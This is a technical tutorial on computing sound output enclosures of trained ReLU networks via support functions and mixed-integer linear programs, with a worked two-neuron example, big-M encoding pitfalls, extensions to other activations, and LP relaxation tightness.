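# Bounding the outputs of ReLU networks with support functions and mixed-integer linear programming

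## ReLU networks, output sets and support functions

A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinear component is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After training, the network is a fixed function f from input vectors to output vectors. It is hard to rely on such a network in a controller or a vehicle, because tests cover only finitely many of the infinitely many possible inputs, and a slight change of input sometimes produces a badly wrong output. Reachability analysis aims to give a guarantee for every allowed input by working out which outputs can occur.

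For most networks, the exact set of possible outputs has far too many pieces to list. It takes less computation to find a region that encloses the set. To do this, we choose several directions in output space, compute how far the outputs extend in each, and keep the region that satisfies all of these limits. Each limit is a value of the support function, a standard object of convex geometry. For a ReLU network, it is also the optimal value of a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of optimisation problem for which mature software exists.

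### The network and its output set

A feedforward network passes a vector through a sequence of layers. Write h⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input. Hidden layer k has a weight matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ and a bias vector b⁽ᵏ⁾, and it computes

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, then h⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾),

with ReLU acting on each entry separately. One entry is one neuron. The number z that enters its ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation, and the neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so f(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁾h⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁾. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, fit the same description: as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, point out, they are fully connected networks in which many connections are missing and others share a weight.

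The input set X contains the inputs under study. Here X is always a polytope, a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Very often it is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The output set, or reachable set, is Y = f(X), the set of all f(x) with x in X.

A network with one input, two hidden neurons and two outputs is small enough to work out by hand, and it will serve as the running example. Its input x ranges over [−1, 1]. The hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1/2), and the outputs are y₁ = h₁ − 2h₂ and y₂ = h₁. As x moves from −1 to 1, the neurons switch on one after the other:

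| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output (y₁, y₂) | Piece of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | inactive | inactive | (0, 0) | the point (0, 0) |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 | active | inactive | (x, x) | segment from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) |
| 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 | active | active | (1 − x, x) | segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1) |

So Y is a bent path from (0, 0) through (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1).

### Why the output set is a union of polytopes

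The table shows in miniature what happens in every ReLU network. Fix a pattern, that is, a choice of active or inactive for each neuron. An active ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by 1 and an inactive one multiplies it by 0, so under a fixed pattern nothing nonlinear remains. With one hidden layer, and with a vector a that has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one,

f(x) = W⁽²⁾ diag(a) (W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾) + b⁽²⁾.

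This is an affine function Tx + t, where the matrix T and vector t are fixed. Adding layers only adds factors to the product.

The inputs that produce a given pattern also form a polytope. Under the pattern, every pre-activation is an affine function of x, because the layers before it are affine. The pattern therefore adds one linear inequality per neuron to those that define X: z ≥ 0 if the neuron is active and z ≤ 0 if it is inactive. Neighbouring regions overlap where some z equals 0, but both formulas give the same output there because, as Huchette and colleagues note, f is continuous. An affine function maps a polytope to a polytope, and a network with N hidden neurons has at most 2ᴺ patterns. Hence f is piecewise affine (much of the literature writes "piecewise linear") and Y is a finite union of polytopes.

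That union is usually not convex. A set is convex when it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In the running example, Y is not convex because it contains (0, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 1/2), since y₂ = 1/2 only when x = 1/2, and then y₁ is also 1/2.

Many patterns never occur. In the example, the second neuron cannot be active while the first is inactive, since that would require both x ≥ 1/2 and x ≤ 0, so only three of the four patterns remain. The reduction can be enormous in larger networks, but not enough to make listing the pieces a general solution. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, computed Y exactly by propagating a union of polyhedra through the network one layer at a time. Their test network had random weights, three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden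 layers of seven neurons. Its 49 neurons allow 2⁴⁹ patterns, more than 500 trillion, but the computation ended with 1,250 polyhedra. It took about 21 minutes on a personal computer (12 with four cores in parallel), which is slow for a network of that size.

The count is also not guaranteed to stay low. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with a single input and four neurons per layer, in which each layer folds the interval [0, 1] onto itself four times. With L such layers the function has 4ᴸ affine pieces, so ten layers, with 40 neurons in total, produce more than a million. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) still describe calculating all regions and their arrangement exactly as intractable for most networks.

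### Support functions and half-spaces

Take a direction d, which is just a nonzero vector in output space, and ask how far Y extends that way. The answer is the support function

ρ(d) = max { d·y : y ∈ Y },

where d·y is the dot product, d₁y₁ + d₂y₂ in two dimensions. The maximum exists because Y is a finite union of polytopes and each of these is closed and bounded. Geometrically, slide a line (in higher dimensions, a hyperplane) perpendicular to d outwards until it is about to lose contact with Y. If d has length 1, then ρ(d) is the signed distance from the origin to the line in that last position. Doubling d doubles ρ(d) and leaves the line where it was.

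Every output y satisfies d·y ≤ ρ(d), so all of Y lies in the supporting half-space {y : d·y ≤ ρ(d)}. A single half-space says little, since it limits the outputs on one side only. With a finite list of directions d⁽¹⁾, …, d⁽ᵐ⁾, a template, the half-spaces intersect in

P = {y : d⁽ⁱ⁾·y ≤ ρ(d⁽ⁱ⁾) for i = 1, …, m},

and P contains Y. The term comes from the study of dynamical systems, where for example Frehse, in *Computing Maximizer Trajectories of Affine Dynamics for Reachability*, speaks of template directions. P is an overapproximation: it misses no reachable output and may include unreachable points. How many it includes depends on the choice of directions, but each face of P is at least in the right place, because some actual output attains the maximum and so touches it.

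For the running example ρ has a closed form. A linear function on a straight segment takes its largest value at an endpoint, so only the three corners of the path matter, and

ρ(d) = max(0, (d₁ + d₂)/2, d₂).

For d = (1, 0), the support function equals 1/2, so Y lies in the half-space y₁ ≤ 1/2, whose boundary touches Y at the bend. For d = (1, 1), it equals 1, and the line y₁ + y₂ = 1 touches Y along the segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1).

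There is a gap to close here. Textbooks on convex analysis typically define the support function for convex sets, as do Girard and Le Guernic, in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems using Support Functions*, and Y is generally not convex. The definition still makes sense, but what it measures is the convex hull of Y, written conv(Y), which is the set of all weighted averages of points in Y. The proof is short. Since conv(Y) contains Y, the maximum of d·y over conv(Y) is at least ρ(d). Conversely, take any point p = λ₁y⁽¹⁾ + … + λₙy⁽ⁿ⁾ of the hull, with each y⁽ʲ⁾ in Y and nonnegative weights λⱼ that sum to 1. Then

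d·p = λ₁ d·y⁽¹⁾ + … + λₙ d·y⁽ⁿ⁾ ≤ (λ₁ + … + λₙ) ρ(d) = ρ(d),

so no point of the hull extends further than Y does. The two sets have the same support function.

A closed convex set is the intersection of its supporting half-spaces, so a richer template can bring P as close to conv(Y) as one likes, but P always contains conv(Y). In the example, conv(Y) is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), so P contains the unreachable point (0, 1/2) for every possible template. This limitation is not specific to ReLU. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) also obtains an outer approximation of the convex hull from finitely many support values, for networks with smooth activation functions.

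An upper bound on ρ(d) also gives a valid half-space, which is useful because the exact maximum can be hard to compute. If r ≥ ρ(d), then d·y ≤ ρ(d) ≤ r for every y in Y, so the half-space d·y ≤ r is still valid, only looser. In the example, y₁ ≤ 0.6 holds for all outputs even though 0.6 is not the maximum. A number below ρ(d) does not give a valid bound, because it cuts off outputs that really occur. Sampling errs in this direction. Evaluating the example at x = −1, 0 and 1 gives the outputs (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and a bound based on these three points would wrongly imply that y₁ never exceeds 0.

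### Linear and mixed-integer linear programs

Computing ρ(d) is an optimisation problem, and which software can solve it depends on its type. A linear program (LP) has real-valued variables, a linear expression to maximise or minimise (the objective), and constraints that are linear equations or inequalities. For example, maximising 3u + 2v subject to u + v ≤ 4, u ≤ 3, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 is an LP. Its solution is u = 3 and v = 1, with value 11. Solvers handle even large LPs efficiently.

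A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program (LP) in which some of the variables must take integer values. Often these are binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. A binary variable can express a choice between two alternatives that linear inequalities over real variables cannot express alone. In general, MILPs are much harder to solve than LPs. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) was an early application of MILP to ReLU networks and used the Gurobi solver.

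Both types appear in the support function of a ReLU network. Maximising d·x over a polytope {x : cⱼ·x ≤ eⱼ for all j} is an LP, which Le Guernic and Girard write out in *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems Using Support Functions*. On one region of the network, f(x) = Tx + t, so maximising d·f(x) there is also an LP. The support function ρ(d) is the largest of these maximum values over all the regions. For the running example and d = (1, 0), the three LPs have the values 0, 1/2 and 1/2, so ρ(d) = 1/2, as before.

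Solving one LP per region is again limited by the number of regions. A MILP avoids listing the regions by encoding the whole network once, with a binary variable a for each neuron that equals 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Each activation pattern then corresponds to one setting of the binaries. The solver optimizes over inputs and patterns together, and it can often rule out large groups of patterns without examining each one. The same approach works beyond ReLU networks. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) encloses nonlinear functions in unions of polyhedra and then writes a MILP whose solutions are exactly the points of the enclosure.

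### From linear systems to networks

Researchers used support functions in reachability analysis well before applying them to neural networks. They studied linear systems xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + vₖ, where the starting state lies in a convex set and each disturbance vₖ lies in a convex set V. The task is to find all states the system can reach after k steps. An exact description of this set grows with every step, but simplifying it at every step adds states the system cannot reach, and this error carries forward and grows in later steps.

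In 2008 Girard and Le Guernic avoided this by never building the set. If S is a convex set with support function ρ_S, then the support function of its image AS in direction d is ρ_S(Aᵀd), and adding a disturbance from V adds ρ_V(d). Their method therefore only has to multiply the direction by the transposed matrices and evaluate the support functions of the starting set and of V in the resulting directions. For a random system with 500 dimensions, 100 steps and a single direction, this took 0.28 seconds, compared with 85.9 seconds for their earlier algorithm. They credit Varaiya (1998) with an earlier use of the idea, and in 2009 they extended their method to hybrid systems, which switch between several linear modes. *Reachability analysis of linear systems using support functions* (Le Guernic and Girard, 2010) gives a fuller account of the linear case.

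The affine part of a network layer follows the same backward rule, with an extra term for the bias. The ReLU has no such rule, and it destroys the convexity on which the scheme depends. Replacing each layer's output set with its convex hull can lose a lot of precision. Suppose that further neurons in the running example compute |y₁| + |y₂ − 1/2|, which is possible because |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). This quantity equals 1/2 everywhere on the bent path Y, but on the hull of Y it takes every value from 0 to 1/2, with the 0 at the unreachable point (0, 1/2). A single MILP that contains all the layers avoids this error because it takes the hull only at the final output.

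The computation has five stages. The first encodes each ReLU with linear constraints and a binary variable. The second finds the proven bounds l and u that these constraints need on each neuron's pre-activation over X. In the third, the solver maximises d·y for each direction d in the template and returns ρ(d) or a proven upper bound on it. The fourth intersects the resulting half-spaces to form the polytope P. The fifth uses P, for instance to check that P, and therefore Y, contains no unsafe outputs.

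## Turning each ReLU into mixed-integer constraints

The ReLU is the only part of the network that linear constraints cannot express directly. The points (z, h) with h = max(0, z) form a bent line, flat to the left of zero and rising to the right. This line contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 1/2), so it is not convex, and linear inequalities can only describe convex sets. Adding real-valued variables does not help, because the projection of a convex set onto two of its coordinates is also convex. One binary variable is enough, because it can select either the flat part or the rising part, each of which is a straight segment.

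### One neuron

Suppose we have proved that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in X, with l < 0 < u. Simple interval arithmetic on the weights is enough to find such bounds. The neuron's output h then satisfies

- h ≥ z
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- h ≤ u·a
- a ∈ {0, 1}.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) use this form in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* and prove it correct by checking both values of a.

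| Constraint | If a = 1 (active) | If a = 0 (inactive) |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ z | with h ≤ z, gives h = z | with h = 0, gives z ≤ 0 |
| h ≥ 0 | with h = z, gives z ≥ 0 | with h ≤ 0, gives h = 0 |
| h ≤ z − l(1 − a) | becomes h ≤ z | becomes h ≤ z − l, which holds because h = 0 and z ≥ l |
| h ≤ u·a | becomes h ≤ u, which holds because h = z ≤ u | becomes h ≤ 0 |

When a = 1, the constraints reduce to h = z with 0 ≤ z ≤ u, which is the rising segment of the ReLU. When a = 0, they reduce to h = 0 with l ≤ z ≤ 0, which is the flat segment. Together, the two segments form the graph of the ReLU between l and u.

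Each of the two upper limits on h matters for only one value of a. For the other value, a constant loosens the limit enough that it has no effect. Optimisers call this the big-M method, where M is any constant large enough to switch a constraint off. Here the two constants are −l and u.

At z = 0 the segments meet, and the constraints allow either value of the binary a. This ambiguity is harmless because h = 0 in both cases.

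A stable neuron needs no binary variable, and a single equation replaces its four inequalities. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active on all of X and the equation is h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive on all of X and the equation is h = 0.

### The whole program

Write the input set as X = {x : Cx ≤ e}, and let the network have L − 1 hidden layers followed by an affine output layer. The program for direction d is to maximise d·y subject to

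- Cx ≤ e, with h⁽⁰⁾ = x
- z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ for each hidden layer k = 1, …, L − 1
- the four inequalities and a ∈ {0, 1} for every unstable neuron
- h = z for every neuron that is always active, and h = 0 for every neuron that is always inactive
- y = W⁽ᴸ⁾h⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁾.

Everything here is linear except the requirement that the binary variables equal 0 or 1. The weights and biases are known numbers, so a product such as W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ is linear in the unknown h. Fischetti and Jo (2017) point out in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* that the weights become variables in training, which makes these products bilinear, so the model suits only networks that have already been trained.

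With n inputs, N hidden neurons of which s are unstable, and q outputs, the program has n + 2N + q real variables and s binaries. It has N + q equations for the affine parts, N − s equations for the stable neurons, 4s inequalities for the unstable ones, and the inequalities that define X, which number 2n if X is a box. A network of the size that Xiang, Tran and Johnson analysed has 3 inputs, 49 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. If X is a box and every neuron is unstable, the program represents all 2⁴⁹ patterns with only 103 real variables, 49 binaries, 51 equations and 202 inequalities.

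*ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) notes that the size of the formulation grows linearly with the number of hidden neurons. The time to solve it can grow much faster, because s binary variables have 2ˢ possible settings.

A different direction d changes only the objective. The constraints stay the same, so one encoding serves the whole template.

### Why the program is exact

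The claim is that a pair (x, y) is part of some feasible point of the program exactly when x is in X and y = f(x).

Every input-output pair of the network with input x in X is feasible. For such an x, we give each z and h the value the network computes, and set a = 1 where z > 0 and a = 0 elsewhere. The affine equations hold by construction. Because the bounds are valid, l ≤ z ≤ u at every neuron, and the table above shows that all four inequalities hold.

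For the converse, take any feasible point. Its x lies in X, and h⁽⁰⁾ = x. Suppose h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ equals what the network computes at layer k − 1. The affine equation then makes z⁽ᵏ⁾ correct, and the inequalities give h = max(0, z) at every unstable neuron, whichever value its binary has. Stable neurons are correct because their bounds are valid. So h⁽ᵏ⁾ is correct. By induction every layer is correct, so y = f(x).

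Maximising d·y over the feasible points is therefore the same as maximising d·f(x) over X, so the optimum is ρ(d). The solution also contains an input x\* with d·f(x\*) = ρ(d). Running the network on x\* confirms, without trusting the solver, that the outputs reach this value in direction d, but we still rely on the solver's proof that they reach no further.

Fischetti and Jo point out that any input in X yields a feasible point after a single pass through the network, whereas in many models with big-M constraints it is hard to find even one feasible point. Fixing the binaries at random, however, may give a pattern that no input produces.

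### The running example in full

In the running example, the input range gives the bounds −1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1 and −3/2 ≤ z₂ ≤ 1/2, so both neurons are unstable. For d = (1, 0) the program is to maximise y₁ subject to

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- z₁ = x and z₂ = x − 1/2
- h₁ ≥ z₁, h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≤ z₁ + (1 − a₁), h₁ ≤ a₁
- h₂ ≥ z₂, h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≤ z₂ + (3/2)(1 − a₂), h₂ ≤ (1/2)a₂
- y₁ = h₁ − 2h₂ and y₂ = h₁
- a₁, a₂ ∈ {0, 1}.

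With only two binaries, we can go through all four settings by hand.

| a₁ | a₂ | Inputs left | y₁ | Largest y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 | x | 1/2, at x = 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 − x | 1/2, at x = 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | none | – | – |

The optimum is 1/2, attained at x = 1/2, which agrees with ρ(1, 0) from the closed formula. At this point z₁ = h₁ = 1/2 and z₂ = h₂ = 0, so y = (1/2, 1/2), which is the bend in the path. Because z₂ = 0 is the boundary between the second neuron's inactive and active states, a solver may return either a₂ = 0 or a₂ = 1. The impossible pattern a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1 has no feasible point, so no extra constraint is needed to exclude it.

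### Limits that are too small

The four inequalities also force z to lie in [l, u], since a = 1 gives z = h ≤ u and a = 0 gives 0 ≤ z − l. This removes no inputs if the bounds are valid, but if a bound is wrong, it removes every input that violates it.

Suppose that in the running example someone uses 1/4 instead of 1/2 as the upper limit on z₂. Then x − 1/2 ≤ 1/4, so the program excludes every input above 3/4. Maximising y₂ now gives 3/4, although the network outputs (0, 1) at x = 1. The half-space y₂ ≤ 3/4 excludes this output, so the enclosure is unsound, and a safety check based on it could approve an unsafe network. The solver's answer shows no sign of the mistake, because the program is feasible and the point it returns, x = 3/4 with y = (1/4, 3/4), is a genuine input-output pair. In direction (1, 0) the answer is still correct, since the maximum is at x = 1/2, which the program still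 allows.

If a neuron has a binary variable, a wrong limit on z can only remove points from the feasible set. Wrongly classing a neuron as stable can also add points that the network never produces, because the program then sets h = 0 where the network computes a positive number, or h = z where the network computes 0.

The lower limit is easier to overlook. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2018) uses one constant M for all neurons and requires it to exceed the largest possible output of any node. This condition is not sufficient. Because the output of a ReLU is never negative, the condition makes M large enough to replace u but not necessarily −l. In the running example no neuron outputs more than 1, so M = 1.1 meets the condition. At x = −1, however, z₂ = −3/2, and the inequality h₂ ≤ z₂ + M for the inactive neuron becomes h₂ ≤ −0.4,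 which contradicts h₂ ≥ 0. The constraints exclude all inputs below −0.6 in this way. This is harmless here, because those inputs give the same output, (0, 0), as x = −0.5. But if a third hidden neuron h₃ = ReLU(−x) were passed on as a third output, the program would report a maximum of 0.6 for it, when the true maximum is 1. The paper suggests estimating M from norms of the weight matrices, which limit the size of z regardless of sign, so code that follows this advice would normally be safe.

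Limits that are too large do not have this problem. With l = −1000 and u = 1000 for both neurons, the running example has the same feasible pairs (x, y) as before. Loose limits slow the solver but keep the result correct, so any doubt about a bound is a reason to loosen it.

### How the encoding entered the field

The big-M method long predates its use on neural networks, and Dutta and colleagues describe the encoding as standard in optimisation. Between May and December 2017, five groups published versions of it for trained ReLU networks, to answer different questions.

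Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess came first, with *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* in May 2017. To measure how much disturbance a classifier tolerates, they minimise the total change to an input that makes the classifier lose confidence in its class. Their program contains the network twice, once for the original input and once for the disturbed one. They use interval arithmetic to compute a constant M for each neuron such that −M ≤ z ≤ M. They list six inequalities, but four suffice. In the notation used here, the extra two are z ≤ aM, which follows from z ≤ h ≤ aM, and z ≥ −(1 − a)M, which follows from 0 ≤ h ≤ z + (1 − a)M. In an appendix lemma, they claim that the binary variable a is 1 exactly when z ≥ 0. This overlooks z = 0, where a can also be 0, but the encoding remains correct because both values give h = 0.

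Lomuscio and Maganti followed in June with *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, which poses a pure feasibility problem. They add linear constraints that describe a set of outputs, set the objective to the constant 0, and prove that the network can reach the set if and only if the program has a solution. They use a single "sufficiently large" constant M for the whole network. In one test, a small network balanced a pole on a cart by rating a push to the left and a push to the right. For a range of states in which the pole leans to the right, they checked whether the rating for the right push always exceeds the rating for the left push by at least 100. The solver found no counterexample.

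In terms of support functions, that answer means that ρ(1, −1) ≤ −100 when the left push is the first output. It does not give the smallest margin by which the controller clears the threshold, which maximising the difference directly would provide. A feasibility solver can still find ρ(d) to any accuracy by repeatedly checking whether some input x satisfies d·f(x) ≥ r. If such an input exists, then ρ(d) ≥ r, and otherwise ρ(d) < r, so bisection halves the interval known to contain ρ(d) with each check. Ten checks reduce an interval of length 1 to less than a thousandth, but each check requires solving a separate MILP.

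In September 2017, Dutta, Jha and colleagues used questions of this kind in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* to find the range of a single output. They asked the solver whether any input could beat the best value that a local search had found. Their 2018 paper writes the problem as a maximisation and states the theorem that the program is always feasible and bounded, and that a network input attains its optimum. This maximisation is the support-function program for one output and the directions +1 and −1.

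Tjeng and colleagues (November) and Fischetti and Jo (December) gave each neuron separate lower and upper limits. Fischetti and Jo did not claim their model was new, because they had learned that others had independently proposed a similar one to count a network's linear regions. In one application, they maximised the output of a single hidden neuron in a network that recognises handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of eight neurons each. This maximum is a value of the support function for the hidden layer's outputs. Each of these programs took under a second to solve, while their preliminary gradient-based search often failed to find any input that gave the neuron an output clearly above zero.

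| Work | Limits on z | Binary = 1 means | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | −M to M, one M per neuron | active | minimises a disturbance |
| Lomuscio and Maganti | one M for the whole network | inactive | looks for a feasible point |
| Dutta and colleagues (2018) | one M for the whole network | inactive | maximises and minimises an output |
| Fischetti and Jo | separate limits per neuron | inactive | optimises over neurons or inputs |
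| Tjeng and colleagues | separate l and u per neuron | active | looks for a misclassified input, or minimises its distance |

Replacing a by 1 − a converts one convention for the binary variable into the other. Anyone who copies constraints from several papers risks mixing the two in the same program. Suppose h ≤ z + M·t comes from a paper where t = 1 means inactive, and h ≤ M·t comes from one where t = 1 means active. With t = 1, both upper bounds are then loose, so the program no longer describes the network. At z = 0, for example, h can take any value from 0 to M when it should be 0.

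Today's leading verification tools mostly combine fast bounding methods on graphics processors with their own branch and bound, as *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes, instead of passing this program to a general solver. When such a tool splits a problem on a neuron, it treats the active and inactive cases separately, and these are the same two cases that the binary variable a encodes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) still presents MILP as one of the standard frameworks for certifying trained models.

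### Indicator constraints

Fischetti and Jo start from a different description of the ReLU. They split the pre-activation into a positive and a negative part, z = h − s with h ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0. For z = 2 the intended split is h = 2 and s = 0, but h = 5 and s = 3 also satisfies these conditions, so another condition is needed to prevent both parts from being positive. Minimising h + s would work in isolation, but in a larger program it would distort the answer by favouring inputs with small pre-activations. The condition h·s = 0 enforces the intended split but is not linear.

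They choose indicator constraints, which are "if … then" rules that modern MILP solvers accept directly. With a = 1 meaning that the ReLU is active, the rules are that if a = 1 then s ≤ 0, and if a = 0 then h ≤ 0. The user does not have to supply l and u, but the solver may work out its own values for them and turn the rules into s ≤ −l(1 − a) and h ≤ u·a. Substituting s = h − z turns the first of these into h ≤ z − l(1 − a) and s ≥ 0 into h ≥ z, so the result is the original four inequalities.

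Indicator constraints protect the user from entering a limit that is too small, but they do not make the problem easier to solve. Fischetti and Jo warn that these constraints tend to produce very hard instances, and *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* repeats the warning and uses explicit limits instead.

### Other layers and activation functions

Several common layers need no binary variables. Convolutions and average pooling are linear, and Tjeng and colleagues note that batch normalisation and dropout are also linear after training. Skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more later layers, only add a term to an affine equation, for instance z⁽³⁾ = W⁽³⁾h⁽²⁾ + Vh⁽¹⁾ + b⁽³⁾. Huchette and colleagues describe an alternative that adds units to pass the values through the layers in between. If those values come from ReLUs, they are never negative,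 so the added units are always active and need no binary variables either.

Max-pooling outputs the largest of several numbers, h = max(v₁, …, vₘ). Given limits lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ, Tjeng and colleagues use one binary per input, require that the binaries add up to 1, and for each i impose

vᵢ ≤ h ≤ vᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ),

where Uᵢ is the largest upper limit among the other inputs. The input with aᵢ = 1 satisfies h = vᵢ, and since h is at least as large as every input, it must be the maximum. For any other input, the right-hand side is at least Uᵢ, which is no smaller than the maximum, so the constraint has no effect. Inputs that can never win drop out beforehand. With ranges [0, 4], [1, 3] and [−2, 1/2], for example, the third number is always smaller than the second, and only two candidates remain.

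Cheng and colleagues break a maximum of four numbers into maxima of two. A maximum of two is itself a ReLU in disguise, max(v₁, v₂) = v₂ + ReLU(v₁ − v₂), so the encoding from the start of this section covers it with one binary. The same trick works for other piecewise-linear activation functions in the survey by Huchette and colleagues:

- Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small ε instead of replacing them with zero, is εz + (1 − ε)ReLU(z).
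- Hard tanh, which cuts z off at −1 and 1, is −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1).
- Hard sigmoid, which cuts z + 1/2 off at 0 and 1, is ReLU(z + 1/2) − ReLU(z − 1/2).

All three encodings are exact, with one binary for leaky ReLU and at most two for each of the others.

Softmax, which turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, contains exponentials and has no exact linear encoding, but comparisons between two classes' probabilities can be written as linear constraints on the scores. Cheng and colleagues use the fact that the probability of class i is at least α times that of class j exactly when yᵢ − yⱼ ≥ ln α, where yᵢ and yⱼ are the two classes' scores. For example, "class i is at least twice as probable as class j" becomes yᵢ − yⱼ ≥ ln 2, so the program can leave out the softmax layer.

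Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh have to be enclosed, because no finite number of straight pieces matches them exactly. Dutta and colleagues (2018) divide the range of z into intervals [cᵢ, cᵢ₊₁]. On each interval they choose a line αᵢz + βᵢ and an error εᵢ such that the true curve stays within εᵢ of the line. One binary tᵢ per interval, with the tᵢ adding up to 1, selects the interval that contains z. The output then has to satisfy

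αᵢz + βᵢ − εᵢ − K(1 − tᵢ) ≤ h ≤ αᵢz + βᵢ + εᵢ + K(1 − tᵢ),

with similar constraints that place z between cᵢ and cᵢ₊₁ when tᵢ = 1. For tanh on [−1/2, 1/2], the line h = z with ε = 0.038 will do.

As before, the big-M constant K can be too small. The paper sets K to twice a bound on the activation's output, which for tanh means K = 2. If z = −4 and the interval [−1/2, 1/2] is switched off, that interval's constraint should have no effect. Instead, it limits the output to at most −4 + 0.038 + 2, or about −1.96, which excludes the true value of tanh(−4), about −1. A safe K has to cover the largest gap between the curve and each line over the whole range of z, not only over the line's own interval.

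With a sufficient K, every true input-output pair is feasible, but so are pairs in which h lies elsewhere in the band around the line. The optimum is therefore an upper bound on ρ(d). It still gives a valid half-space, but the network's true output at the solution's input may not attain it. In a network with one hidden layer, if the bands for hidden neuron j have errors of at most εⱼ, then h can differ from the true activation by at most 2εⱼ. If neuron j enters d·y with weight vⱼ, the optimum exceeds ρ(d) by at most the sum of 2|vⱼ|εⱼ. In deeper networks, later layers can magnify the error. Halving the width of the intervals reduces each error to roughly a quarter but doubles the number of binary variables.

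Cheng and colleagues approximate the arctangent with a curve instead of lines. Between −1 and 1 they use the formula (π/4)z + 0.273z(1 − |z|), whose error is below 0.0038, and outside that range they rewrite the arctangent in terms of 1/z. This approximation is accurate with few pieces, but it makes the constraints quadratic, so the problem is no longer a MILP.

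## Bounding each neuron and tightening the relaxation

The MILP is exact for any valid limits l and u on the neurons' pre-activations, but the width of these limits strongly affects how long the solver takes. Solvers get upper bounds on the maximum from the LP relaxation, a linear program in which each binary variable may take any value from 0 to 1. Narrower limits tighten this relaxation and also show more neurons to be stable, and stable neurons need no binary variable. Finding narrower limits also takes computing time, which has to be weighed against the time they save the solver.

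### The triangle relaxation

Take one unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, and let a be any number from 0 to 1. Two of the four inequalities contain a, namely h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a). Solving each for a, and remembering that −l is positive, gives

h/u ≤ a ≤ (z − l − h)/(−l).

A suitable a can exist only if the left side is no larger than the right side, which means −l·h ≤ u(z − l − h). Collecting the terms in h turns this into

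h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The value of a must also lie between 0 and 1, which requires h ≤ u and h ≤ z − l. Both follow from the new inequality together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so they add nothing. Without a, the relaxed neuron is therefore

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle in the (z, h) plane with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its two lower sides are the graph of the ReLU over [l, u], and its upper side joins the two ends of the graph. The triangle is the convex hull of the graph, so no linear inequalities in z and h alone can give a tighter relaxation. Its area is −l·u/2, so halving both limits reduces it to a quarter.

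In the running example the true maximum of y₁ = h₁ − 2h₂ is 1/2. A large y₁ needs a large h₁ and a small h₂, so at the relaxation's optimum h₁ lies on the upper side of its triangle and h₂ on the lower sides of its own. With the exact limits −1 and 1 for z₁ = x, the upper side is h₁ = (x + 1)/2. The lower sides for the second neuron are h₂ = max(0, x − 1/2). The relaxation therefore maximises

(x + 1)/2 − 2 max(0, x − 1/2)

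over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. This expression rises with slope 1/2 until x = 1/2 and then falls with slope −3/2, so the maximum is 3/4, with h₁ = 3/4 and h₂ = 0.

Now suppose that both neurons have the valid but loose bounds l = −10 and u = 10. The upper side for the first neuron becomes h₁ = 10(x + 10)/20 = (x + 10)/2. The relaxation's maximum is still at x = 1/2, but its value rises to 10.5/2 = 5.25. The MILP still gives 0.5, but the solver has to reduce its upper bound from 5.25 instead of 0.75.

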